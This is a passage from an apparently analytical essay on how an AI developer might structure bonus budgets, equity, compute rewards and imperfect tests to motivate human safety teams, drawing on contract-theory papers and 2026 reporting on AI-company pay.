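This is largest when λ(1 − λ) is largest, at λ = 1/2, whatever the costs are.

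A team's share matters only when both teams succeed. Team 2 faces a stronger rival, so more of its successes coincide with the other team's, and its share matters more to it. But its effort is also harder to raise. At an equal split, these two effects cancel exactly once each team has adjusted to the other.

If the developer values one team's success more than the other's, it should give that team a larger share. Team 1 should get three quarters when its success is worth about 1.42 times team 2's, and full priority when it is worth at least 2.25 times as much. Team 2 should get full priority when team 1's success is worth at most 0.545 times its own. The thresholds for full priority depend on the costs, and would be about 2.33 and 0.5 if C₂ were 3.

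The table also shows that the exact split matters much less than paying out the whole budget. Replacing piece rates with any of the last three contracts adds at least 0.25 expected successes, while those three differ by only 0.02. Even at the 2.25 threshold, a developer that keeps the equal split loses only about 3% of what it could have had. Whether equal shares remain best with three or more teams whose costs differ is an open question.

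### If the developer can keep what it does not spend

A Luce contract can also help a developer that has other uses for the money. Suppose the developer wants two teams to succeed with probabilities of 0.452 and 0.194. Every contract that produces these probabilities and pays nothing for failure costs about $558,000 on average, because the average payment depends only on the probabilities.

The most the developer could owe varies much more. Under a Luce contract, it is $1 million. Piece rates would have to be about $903,000 and $774,000, so the developer would owe $1.68 million if both teams succeeded. An all-or-nothing team bonus would have to total about $6.4 million, paid in the 9% of rounds in which both teams succeed. Even with that bonus, the teams might still settle on making no effort.

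Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that this ordering holds generally. If a Luce contract can produce a given combination of probabilities, its total payment has the lowest maximum and the lowest variance of any contract that produces that combination without paying for failure. This would presumably help a finance department that must hold money in reserve.

A Luce contract can't produce every combination of success probabilities, though. A developer might want a 50% chance of success from team 2 but only 10% from team 1. Piece rates of $2 million for team 2 and $200,000 for team 1 would achieve this. Under a Luce contract, a budget large enough to motivate team 2 would motivate team 1 far more than the developer wanted, because team 1 would collect the whole budget whenever it succeeded and team 2 failed.

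### Contracts that must treat teams alike

Different weights for different teams may be hard to defend inside a company. Brüstle and colleagues study what they call anonymous contracts, in which each winner's pay depends only on how many teams succeed. The equal split is one of these, since a lone winner gets $1 million and two winners get $500,000 each.

In their own model, the developer pays with ordinary money and has no fixed budget, and each team either makes the effort or doesn't. The best unrestricted contract then pays each team just enough to cover its effort, which can look very unfair. In their example, each of two teams has a 50% chance of success if it tries, and a success is worth $1 million. The first team's effort costs $100,000 and the second's costs $10,000, so the developer pays the first team $200,000 for a success and the second $20,000 for the same result.

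If the developer must pay both the same rate, the best rate is $200,000, which leaves the developer $800,000 on average instead of $890,000. The loss can be much larger when there are many teams and their chances of success differ widely. In the worst cases, the best possible total value exceeds what the developer can get by a factor that grows with the number of teams or the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of success, whichever is smaller.

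This loss arises partly because payments can't be negative. Brüstle and colleagues prove that if payments could be negative and every team had a different chance of success, an anonymous contract could give the developer the full value of the work minus its cost. But when pay can't fall below zero, widely different chances of success are the hardest case for anonymous contracts.

Anonymous contracts can also have good and bad equilibria. Suppose a success is worth $1 million, and the developer pays $510,000 to a lone winner but nothing if both teams succeed. One team has a 10% chance of success at a cost of $50,000, and the other has a 95% chance at a cost of $475,000. If the weaker team is working, the stronger one won't work, because the chance that both succeed lowers its expected payment below its cost. The developer's expected profit is then $49,000. It would be $465,500 if the stronger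 team worked and the weaker one didn't, which is also an equilibrium. Paying each successful team the same amount however many succeed removes this problem, because each team can then ignore the others.

Equal treatment seems to cause a much smaller loss when the budget is fixed and teams can vary their effort. In our two-team case, there is no loss if the developer values both successes equally. The largest loss, about 23%, occurs only if the developer cares about team 2's success and not at all about team 1's.

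A developer might instead treat teams differently without telling them. In *Opaque Contracts*, Haupt and Hitzig (2023) study a firm that announces the range of bonuses but not who will get which. The announcement must be accurate for the group as a whole.

In one example, taxes and administration make a bonus cost the firm four times as much per dollar in one division as in the other. If the firm is open about its scheme, it pays 1/3 for success in the expensive division and 4/3 in the cheap one. If it is opaque, it tells everyone that half of the staff will get 1/4 and the other half 2, then gives the small bonuses to the expensive division.

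Everyone works equally hard under the opaque scheme, and the firm's payoff rises from about 0.58 to 0.60. This small gain depends on employees not working out that their division determines their bonus. Haupt and Hitzig show that the gain vanishes as employees become more risk-averse, since the firm must pay them for the added uncertainty.

This is unlikely to help a developer with only two or three teams, because the teams would soon tell each other what they knew. It also wouldn't help in Goel and Hann-Caruthers's model. If the developer secretly gave one team priority, and each team thought it had an even chance of having it, both would work exactly as hard as they do under an equal split. To get more effort from them, the developer would have to lead both teams to expect priority, and Haupt and Hitzig's accuracy requirement rules that out.

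### When favouring one competitor makes everyone safer

In the two-team case, giving one team priority never produces more expected successes than splitting the budget equally. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds much stronger reasons to favour one competitor, but in a different kind of contest.

In one model, firms race to build a powerful AI system. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster hurts everyone. Someone outside the race can make computing power cheaper for one firm or all of them.

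A large enough subsidy to a single firm brings the risk of disaster close to zero. The other firms can no longer compete, so the favoured firm has little need to hurry and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely if better performance makes safety harder to achieve, because the firms are still racing, now with more computing power.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on which firm gets it. A subsidy often reduces the risk if the firm takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increases it if the firm is only somewhat more careful. When performance and safety conflict strongly, halving one firm's price is sometimes worse than giving no subsidy.

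Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many sets of assumptions but did not prove them. They also assume a fixed prize for winning. If a firm gains from better performance even when it has no rivals, a large subsidy may not make it slow down.

The results here differ from Goel and Hann-Caruthers's because a firm in the race can spend its subsidy on performance, while a team earns a safety bonus only by succeeding at its safety task. If a developer gives one of two rival product teams extra computing power and hopes the team will use it for testing, the situation is closer to the race. A modest amount of extra computing power could then do more harm than good.

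### How much depends on the assumptions

The small-budget assumption matters little, because without it the theorem fails only where some team is certain to succeed, and no realistic bonus makes a safety result certain. As an example of such a failure, suppose the developer had $3 million and gave team 1 priority. Team 1 would be certain to succeed, so team 2 would never be paid and would do nothing. Piece rates of $2 million and $1 million would be better, since team 1 would still be certain to succeed and team 2 would choose 0.25.

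Independence is less plausible, because the same events often affect several teams. Suppose nobody attacks in one year out of four, and both teams succeed that year whatever they do. Effort then affects the bonus only in the other three years, so the teams behave as if the budget were $750,000. Under an equal split, the success probabilities they choose for a year with attacks fall from 0.452 and 0.194 to about 0.35 and 0.16. Paying out the whole budget is still best, because the years without attacks reduce every incentive in the same proportion.

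Other links between results may change the best contract. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite earlier work in which joint rewards are best when one team's success makes another's less likely, or when the developer wants teams to help each other. The model also doesn't fit several contractors looking for the same flaw, because in the model each contractor has its own task.

Safety results are rarely just pass or fail. If the developer counts four or fewer serious flaws as a success, a team gains nothing by reducing the number from four to zero. Goel and Hann-Caruthers leave the case of results with several levels to future research. The best contract can also become much harder to compute when each team chooses among many combinations of actions. *One Action Too Many* proves that, for a broad class of such problems with a budget, no efficient method is guaranteed to come close to the best contract.

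The developer must also be able to tell whether a team succeeded, and the teams must trust it to judge this honestly. Without a verifiable result, knowing that the whole budget will be paid out gives a team little idea of how much it will get.

An equal split depends very little on the assumption that everyone knows everyone's costs, which looks like the least realistic of the assumptions. A developer that values two teams' successes equally can tell that equal shares are best without knowing the teams' costs. Even if the teams misjudge each other, a success pays at least $500,000 whatever the other team does. So team 1 has no reason to choose less than 0.25, and team 2 has no reason to choose less than 0.125, the values they would choose with piece rates. This is true even if the teams dislike risk.

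With n teams, the guaranteed minimum is the budget divided by n. Under priority, the team that comes second has no guaranteed minimum and may give up if it overestimates its rival.

Unlike piece rates, the equal split gives each team a reason to withhold help from the other, or even to sabotage its work, because a winner gets $500,000 more if the other team fails.

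## Teams that value safety to different degrees

So far the teams have worked only for the bonus. Many people who do safety work would do some of it anyway, because they believe in it or because a success helps their reputation. Staff who hold shares may also gain or lose when safety work succeeds. Suppose all of this is worth s to a team each time it succeeds. This is the team's own stake. A success now brings the team s + b instead of b, so it chooses

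p = (s + b)/C.

With C = 1 and a stake of $400,000, a team succeeds 40% of the time without any bonus. The developer has to decide whether to spend its bonus money on teams that already value safety this much or on teams that value it less.

### Half the difference

If the developer limits its average spending and gains nothing by saving, it can use piece rates, because under such a limit its average bill depends only on the success probabilities it wants.

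If the developer raises a team's bonus slightly, the team's success probability rises at the rate 1/C, which is worth v/C to the developer. The bill rises for two reasons. The developer pays the increase on successes it would have had anyway, at the rate p, and it pays the whole bonus on the new successes, at the rate b/C. Since p = (s + b)/C, the two add up to (s + 2b)/C. An extra dollar spent on this team therefore buys

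v/(s + 2b)

dollars' worth of success. C has dropped out. A team with a harder task responds less to a bonus, but it also succeeds less often, so raising its bonus is cheaper in the same proportion.

Whenever a dollar buys more from one team than from another, the developer should move money to the first. It stops when s + 2b is the same multiple of v for every team that gets a bonus. Calling that multiple m gives

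b = (m·v − s)/2, or zero if that is negative.

A larger budget allows a higher m. At m = 1 the last dollar buys one dollar's worth of success, so a developer that could keep its savings would stop there.

If two teams' successes are equally valuable and both get a bonus, the bonuses differ by half the difference in stakes, whatever the tasks cost. (Under a hard cap, too, two equally valued teams should get equal shares despite unequal costs.)

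In this example, two teams have C = 1, and each team's success is worth $1 million. The neutral team has no stake, and the eager team has a stake of $400,000.

| Average budget and rule | Neutral team's bonus | Eager team's bonus | Neutral team's success probability | Eager team's success probability | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $460,000, best division | $500,000 | $300,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.200 |
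| $460,000, equal bonuses | $390,000 | $390,000 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 1.180 |
| $10,000, best division | $100,000 | $0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| $10,000, equal bonuses | $22,000 | $22,000 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.445 |
| $10,000, if the developer could charge for success | $158,000 | −$42,000 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.516 |

With $460,000, equal bonuses produce less than 2% fewer successes than the best allocation, so the choice between them hardly matters. With $10,000, equal bonuses produce 11% fewer. The teams would achieve 0.4 successes without any bonuses, and equal bonuses add less than half as many to that as the best allocation would.

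In the last row, the ban on negative bonuses changes the division of effort itself. A developer with very little money would like to charge the eager team $42,000 for each success and pass the proceeds to the neutral team. The eager team would accept, since a success is worth $400,000 to it. The charge would lower the two teams' total effort cost from $85,000 to $77,000 and raise the number of successes from 0.5 to 0.516. The ban causes distortion in this case because some effort comes from the wrong team. Once the budget passes $40,000, the developer wants to pay both teams and has no use for the charge.

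A flat fee would raise much more than a charge per success, because it would not discourage the work. The eager team would pay up to $80,000 for the chance to do it. A bonus scheme can't collect that money, but lower salaries might recover it if people accept less pay for work they believe in.

### A team that loses when safety work succeeds

A stake can also be negative. Thorough testing may delay a product team's release, so the team loses something when testing succeeds. If that loss is worth $400,000 to the team, it will put in no effort for a smaller bonus.

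If the developer pairs this reluctant team with the neutral one, it should give the reluctant team nothing until the average budget reaches $40,000. Below that level, another success from the neutral team costs less than $400,000, the minimum cost of a first success from the reluctant team. Above $40,000, the reluctant team's bonus starts at $400,000. With a budget of $460,000, the reluctant team gets $700,000 per success and succeeds 30% of the time, while the neutral team gets $500,000 and succeeds half the time.

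So the largest bonus goes to the team that cares least, which also does the least work.

### Motivated agents

Besley and Ghatak (2005) give the ordinary-money version of this formula in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. They study organisations such as schools, hospitals and charities, whose staff may value the organisation's mission apart from their pay. In their model, which also has limited liability, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the payer and what it is worth to the agent, or zero if the agent values success more than the payer does.

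Organisations that receive higher bonuses put in less effort, even though raising any given agent's bonus would make it work harder. In the $460,000 example, the team with the larger bonus succeeds less often. A developer comparing the two teams could easily conclude that bonuses do harm, but that team's bonus is larger because it values safety less.

As evidence, Besley and Ghatak cite studies that found for-profit hospitals pay managers more in performance bonuses, relative to salary, than non-profit hospitals do. This fits the model, but the two kinds of hospital differ in many other ways, so it is weak support for the exact formula.

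If a team could clear u elsewhere and the developer has to match that, the bonus becomes √(2Cu) − s. Suppose both teams in the example could clear $320,000 in jobs unrelated to safety. The neutral team then needs a bonus of $800,000 and the eager team needs $400,000, so the eager team's discount is now its whole stake instead of half. Competition for AI staff makes this case likely. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that Meta hired away more than 20 OpenAI employees, and that OpenAI responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

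The developer can also raise a team's stake in success by giving it work it cares about more. Suppose a safety success is worth $1 million to a developer that keeps any bonus money it doesn't spend, and $200,000 to the team. The developer offers a bonus of $400,000, the team succeeds 60% of the time, and the developer nets $360,000 on average. If the team instead worked on a related problem worth $950,000 to the developer and $400,000 to the team, the bonus would fall to $275,000, the success rate would rise to 67.5%, and the developer would net about $456,000 on average. In Besley and Ghatak's example, the project's value to each side falls at the same rate as the project moves away from that side's ideal, so the best project is exactly halfway between the two ideals.

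### Resentment and concealment

The eager team in the $460,000 example does more and gets $200,000 less for the same result. If its members find out, they may care less about the work. Madsen and colleagues list morale problems from unequal pay among the usual explanations for why firms use so little performance pay. If resentment took even $30,000 off the eager team's $400,000 stake, the advantage over equal bonuses would be gone.

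Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see how motivated everyone else is. A developer can't see this, so it would have to judge from what teams say and how they have performed in the past. Relying on either gives an eager team a reason to hide its motivation.

Suppose the eager team pretends to be neutral. The developer then thinks both teams are neutral and offers each about $480,000. To keep up the pretense, the eager team has to hold its success rate down to 48%, although it would otherwise have chosen 70% for a smaller bonus. It still ends up about $62,000 better off than if it had been open about how much it values safety. The same problem arises when a developer sets a baseline from a team's own record.

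Misjudging the teams' motivation reduces the number of successes even if nobody hides anything. If both teams are really neutral and the developer sets one bonus $200,000 below the other, it loses about 2% of the successes the same money could buy. That is about as much as it loses by ignoring a real difference of $400,000 in stakes. Equal bonuses therefore look like the safer choice unless the budget is tiny or the difference in motivation is obvious.

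Job candidates have the opposite reason to mislead. Anthropic reportedly asks them how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, relaying reports by Axios and Fortune). A candidate who wants the job has an incentive to sound untroubled. The pay scheme also affects who applies. *Sorting with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2006) makes this point about teachers, for whom incentive pay changes who works where as well as how hard they work.

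### Can a bonus weaken conviction?

The own-stake model treats s as fixed, but many psychologists think paying people for work they enjoy can make them value it less, an effect known as crowding out.

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how this could happen among people who reason well. The manager knows something about the task that the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant it is, and chooses the reward with that in mind. The worker sees the reward and asks why she offered it. If managers tend to offer large bonuses for bad tasks, a large bonus lowers the worker's opinion of the task. The worker still tries harder while the bonus lasts, but the lower opinion weakens the effect and remains after the bonus ends.

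A bonus can reduce motivation only if the manager knows something relevant that the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unattractive or the worker's ability is low. If she is more inclined to offer them when prospects are good, a bonus increases motivation. An outside red-teaming firm probably knows its trade better than its client does, so it has little to learn from the size of a bonus. An internal team is more likely to lose motivation if it can't tell whether management will act on its findings. It might take a large bonus for reviewing warnings as a sign that the reviews are tedious and that nobody will read them.

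Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, describe another way a reward can reduce someone's stake in doing good. It makes people doubt why the person did a good deed, and the person may doubt it too. A safety researcher who delays a launch for no personal gain earns respect for it. If the delay also brings a bonus, colleagues may wonder whether money was the motive, and the reputational part of the researcher's stake shrinks.

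The evidence that Bénabou and Tirole review in the earlier paper is mixed. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, some college students received money for working on an interesting puzzle and others didn't. In a free period afterwards, the unpaid students spent significantly more time on it. Other researchers have repeated this many times. Gneezy and Rustichini found that paying people for answers to IQ questions lowered their scores unless the rate was high enough. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss cantons where the government was considering a nuclear waste site, offers of compensation cut support for the site by half. In programmes to help people lose weight or stop smoking, participants who received rewards did better at first and worse in the long run.

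Bénabou and Tirole note, however, that much evidence from economics shows incentives raise effort and performance. The experiments on crowding out mostly involved students or children doing short tasks, and none of those above tested well-paid specialists. But Bénabou and Tirole expect the gap in knowledge that causes crowding out to be larger in new occupations than in standardised jobs, and much AI safety work is new. The long-run results should also worry a developer whose bonus fund runs for a single year.

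Suppose that any bonus, however small, reduces the eager team's stake by a fixed amount. *Why Did You Do that?* models a sudden drop of this kind, which occurs when workers see a reward as controlling. With $460,000 to spend, the developer should still pay the eager team unless the drop exceeds about $186,000, nearly half of the stake. If the drop is larger, the developer should give all the money to the neutral team, which has no conviction to lose. Grepperud and Pedersen (2001) likewise find that under some conditions a payer does best to offer no incentive pay.

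### Shares as a stake in the company

Many AI company employees already have a large financial stake that nobody designed as a safety incentive. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across roughly 4,000 people, according to Jacobs. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports a similar average for its British subsidiary, based on accounts that include salaries as well as share awards. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock pay in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

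The combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees was worth an estimated $232 billion just after the company listed its shares in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is about $44 million each on average, or less than $18 million if the total includes the seven founders. The typical employee probably holds much less than the average.

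These sums can easily outweigh a bonus. Suppose a safety team has ten members, each holding $10 million in shares. Every 1% change in the share price is worth $1 million to the team, as much as the whole bonus budget in the earlier examples. If a safety success prevents an incident that would have cut the price by 0.4%, the shares add $400,000 to the team's stake. If the success instead cuts the price by 0.4% by delaying a release, the shares subtract $400,000, and a team with no other stake becomes the reluctant team.

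Whether shares encourage safety depends on what investors notice. They are likely to notice a delayed launch within hours. The benefit of careful testing is harder to see because it is an incident that doesn't happen. Much of the harm from an incident may also fall on people outside the company, and that harm affects the share price only through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that are bad for profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would not give in to business pressure.

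None of this reporting shows that shares have changed a particular safety decision. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees and others familiar with the company who say it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Growth alone could have caused that struggle.

Restrictions on selling shares affect how far ahead staff have to think. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first results. After that they must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days. A team that finds a serious flaw therefore can't sell quickly before the news gets out. This gives the team a reason to prevent flaws, but also to keep quiet about one until a scheduled sale has gone through.

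Stock options can encourage risk, like a bonus that never falls below zero, because the holder gains if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. This matters less for Anthropic's older options, which let holders buy shares at $2.89 on average, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company first sold shares to the public at $83, so these holders bear almost all of any fall in the price.

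Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the holder's interest in their price either, because a higher price means a larger gift. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged 80% of their holdings. A developer could instead give its safety reviewers more of their pay in cash. They would then have less to lose from a delay, but also less to lose from an incident.

### Paying in compute or time

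Computing power and free research time are non-monetary rewards of the kind Madsen and colleagues study. A team that cares about safety research may value an extra $100,000 of computing power at close to its full price, while a team that doesn't will hardly want it.

Suppose the developer gets back $60,000 in useful research for every $100,000 of computing power it gives the eager team, so each $100,000 of reward has a net cost of $40,000. In the $460,000 example, the developer could replace the eager team's $300,000 cash bonus with computing power that the team values equally. This would have a net cost of $120,000 per success and save $126,000 on average, which the developer could use to raise the neutral team's cash bonus. In Madsen and colleagues' model, the payer uses such rewards until another dollar's worth costs it a full dollar, then switches to cash.

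Awarding bonuses as computing power also gives teams less reason to hide their motivation, because a team that passes for neutral gets cash instead of the resources it wants. But the developer has to check how the team uses the computing power, because it can also speed up capability work, which makes models more powerful and is often hard to distinguish from safety research.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe while limiting what customers lose and how long progress is delayed. Taking computing power for safety research from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait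 longer for better models and for the capacity that becomes free when the research is finished.

Which source is better depends mainly on how much of that freed capacity customers could use. In Gan's main case, customers should give up the computing power if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the total, and capability research should contribute as well if customers would end up with less. The answer also shifts towards taking it from research if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use as well as research, so research's share may be below 64%.

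If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to about 58%, or to about 51% if the lab does more of the safety work early. The 75% is a judgement Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the changes in risk are more informative than the absolute levels. If the starting risk is 25%, doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 14%.

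Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses its computing power, and that the lab has no aims of its own. The model includes neither teams nor hidden effort, so it can't show whether anyone would work harder for a larger allocation. It does suggest a drawback to making teams wait for an allocation, because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later risk and a reward arrives only after a success.

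In the main case of Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. This suggests that a developer could give safety teams their basic allocation at the start and make some of any increase beyond it depend on results. Teams that want to do the research may care a great deal about the extra computing power, and withholding it after a failure would slow safety learning much less than cutting the basic allocation.

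## Safety work that is easy and hard to measure

In the examples so far, the developer has known whether each team succeeded. In practice it usually relies on a test, such as a benchmark score or an outside review, and tests are sometimes wrong. They also cover only part of what the developer cares about, so a team whose pay depends on a test may neglect the rest.

### A test that makes mistakes

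Suppose a test passes a success with probability d and passes a failure with probability f, and the developer pays a bonus b for each pass. Succeeding instead of failing raises the team's chance of a pass by d − f, so a success is worth (d − f)·b to the team. It chooses

p = (d − f)·b/C,

and the developer pays

b·[f + (d − f)·p]

on average. With d = 0.8, f = 0.2, C = 1 and a bonus of $500,000, the team succeeds 30% of the time and the average payment is $190,000. With a perfect test, a bonus of $300,000 would produce the same effort for $90,000.

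The average payment is C·p² + b·f. The first term is what the effort would cost with a perfect test. The second term, here $100,000, is false credit, which wastes money just as paying for luck does.

Missed successes alone do not raise the average payment. If a test never passes a failure but misses half of all successes, the developer can offer $600,000 instead of $300,000 and will pay it half as often. But a developer with a hard cap of $500,000 can't offer that much.

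| Test | Successes that pass | Failures that pass | Bonus needed for p = 0.3 | Average payment at p = 0.3 | Success probability with a $500,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $300,000 | $90,000 | 0.50 |
| Misses half of successes | 50% | 0% | $600,000 | $90,000 | 0.25 |
| Noisy | 80% | 20% | $500,000 | $190,000 | 0.30 |
| Noisy, with a stricter pass mark | 50% | 5% | $667,000 | $123,000 | 0.225 |
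| Two noisy tests, both must pass | 64% | 4% | $500,000 | $110,000 | 0.30 |

The best pass mark depends on the kind of budget. A developer that limits its average spending would choose the stricter mark, because it gets the same effort for $67,000 less. A developer with a hard cap of $500,000 would keep the easier mark, because the stricter one would cut the team's success probability from 0.30 to 0.225. When several teams share a capped budget, a team that passes by mistake can also take money from one that succeeded.

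The last row of the table assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Exactly one pass is then equally likely after a failure or a success, so it is not evidence of effort. If the developer paid for one pass out of two, its average bill would rise from $110,000 to $270,000 without making the team work harder.

Under the informativeness principle, which Holmström proved in 1979 for risk-averse agents, pay should depend on any measure that adds evidence about effort beyond what the other measures provide. Rerunning the same benchmark with the same blind spots adds no new evidence. A record of attempted break-ins is worth including, even though the team doesn't control it, because a year without an incident is better evidence of careful work if many attackers tried.

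If the team dislikes risk, missed successes also mean the developer has to pay more on average to get the same effort. A 15% chance of $600,000 is worth the same on average as a 30% chance of $300,000, but a cautious team values it less and won't work as hard for it.

### Paying for a better test

Suppose the developer has a hard cap of $500,000 and may spend some of it on testing. It could replace the noisy test with one that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. This raises d − f from 0.6 to 0.8, so each bonus dollar has a third more effect. If the new test costs $50,000, the remaining $450,000 produces a success probability of 0.36, compared with 0.30 under the old test with the full budget. The new test is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $125,000, a quarter of the budget.

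With a limit on average spending, the original effort would cost $127,500 under the new test, a saving of $62,500. Most of the saving comes from passing fewer failures. Cutting f to 0.1 without changing d would save about $57,000, while raising d to 0.9 alone would save $14,000.

Closer checking can also add to costs by making workers more likely to quit. Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, ran an experiment with new workers at a Chinese car manufacturer. Some received one extra visit a week from an outside monitor. Their managers rated their work more highly, but significantly more of them quit, and the cost of replacing them exceeded the gain. Other workers, who received a one-time bonus that did not depend on performance, worked longer hours but got no better ratings.

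The monitors also gave workers feedback, so measurement alone may not explain the improvement. Turnover at the factory was already unusually high. But experienced safety researchers are probably much harder to replace than new factory workers, so a developer should worry about driving them away.

### When the measure covers only part of the work

A bonus based on a noiseless test can still reward the wrong work. Suppose a team puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into another. The developer values the result at v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ but can base pay only on the measure m₁a₁ + m₂a₂. The team's cost of effort is (a₁² + a₂²)/2.

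If the developer pays s for each unit of the measure, the team chooses

a₁ = s·m₁ and a₂ = s·m₂.

A higher s makes the team do more of both tasks in the same proportion. A larger bonus cannot correct the mix of tasks, because the measure alone determines it.

The surplus is the value of the work minus its cost to the team. Writing v·m for v₁m₁ + v₂m₂, and v·v and m·m in the same way, the surplus is

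s·(v·m) − s²·(m·m)/2.

It is largest when s = (v·m)/(m·m), which gives (v·m)²/(2·m·m). If the measure matched the developer's values exactly, the surplus would be (v·v)/2. The share that the developer and the team together can keep is therefore

(v·m)² / [(v·v)(m·m)] = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between v and m if we draw them as arrows. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this result from a formula by Feltham and Xie and credits Baker with proposing the cosine as a measure of how well pay matches what matters.

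If the two tasks are equally important and the developer can measure only one, the angle is 45° and half the surplus is lost. If the measure also includes the second task at half its proper weight, 90% of the surplus is kept. So even a crude measure of a neglected task can recover much of the lost surplus.

The formula also covers work that raises the measure without being useful. Suppose only the first task has value, but the second raises the measure twice as fast. The developer's best bonus is then a fifth of what a success is worth, and with that bonus it keeps only a fifth of the surplus.

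Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treats distortion and risk as the two properties that determine a measure's value. In Budde's version, noise multiplies the share kept by

1 / [1 + r·σ²/(m·m)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is how much the team dislikes risk. Suppose r·σ² = 0.25 and the measure covers only one of two equally important tasks. The developer and team keep 50% × 80%, or 40%, of the surplus. Removing all the noise would raise this to 50%. Adding the second task at half weight would raise it to 75% without any reduction in noise.

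This model allows pay to fall below zero and counts the team's rent as part of the surplus. A developer loses less to distortion if its bonuses can't be negative, its average budget is fixed and it has no use for savings. With no noise, it keeps a share of the value equal to the cosine itself, which is 71% in the example where only one of two tasks is measured. The loss is smaller because the developer spends the money that can't motivate the second task on getting more of the first.

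Budde also shows that the rule can fail when effort on one task makes another easier or harder. In his example, the developer values only the first task and the measure counts both equally, so the rule predicts a loss of half the surplus. The actual loss is a quarter, because the tasks make each other easier and the team would do some of the second even under a perfect measure. The loss depends on how closely the team's effort matches the effort the developer wants, and the measure itself can be a poor guide to that.

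### When a bonus takes attention from other work

The opposite happens when a team must divide its attention between tasks. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) study this case in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, assuming that workers find an hour on any task equally burdensome and will do some work without a bonus.

One of their examples is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder has no preference about how to divide the hours and will follow the owner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed more profitable than an hour spent on detail, so the builder gives up detail altogether. The best bonus for speed is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

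Few real tasks are such easy substitutes. Suppose a routine flaw is worth $10,000 to find, and a team must give up one deep investigation worth $150,000 to find ten more. A bonus for finding flaws then costs the developer $50,000 in lost value for every ten extra flaws, in addition to the bonus itself. If the investigation is worth only $80,000, a bonus helps at first. But as the team does fewer investigations, the ones it gives up are likely to be more valuable, so the best bonus may still be small.

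A developer can also encourage unmeasured work by making the alternatives less attractive. If a product team neglects safety because it has a bonus for launching on time, a smaller launch bonus will increase safety work without using any of the safety budget. Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to private business during working hours. An employer can give a salesperson more freedom because commission already rewards selling, but an office worker on a fixed wage needs stricter rules. For a developer, this means limiting side projects most among staff whose safety work is hardest to measure.

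Strong bonuses are safer for people who own the long-term results of their work. At the time of the paper, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores. Franchisees, who ran the rest, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects a store loses part of its future value. An outside red-teaming firm has a similar reason to protect its reputation, if clients can find out about careless work.

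### Benchmarks, flaw counts and incident-free years

A safety benchmark usually gives similar scores when a developer repeats it, so it has little noise, but it suffers from distortion. If ten risks matter equally and the benchmark covers only two of them, equally well, then by the cosine formula a bonus based on it achieves a fifth of the possible surplus, however precise the score. The loss is larger if the team can train the model to score well without making it safer elsewhere.

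If bonuses depend on the number of flaws reported, a team can earn more by reporting ten variants of a minor flaw than by spending the month on a serious one. A team that also writes the code may even gain by leaving flaws to find later. Weighting flaws by severity helps, but then the bonus depends on someone's judgement of severity.

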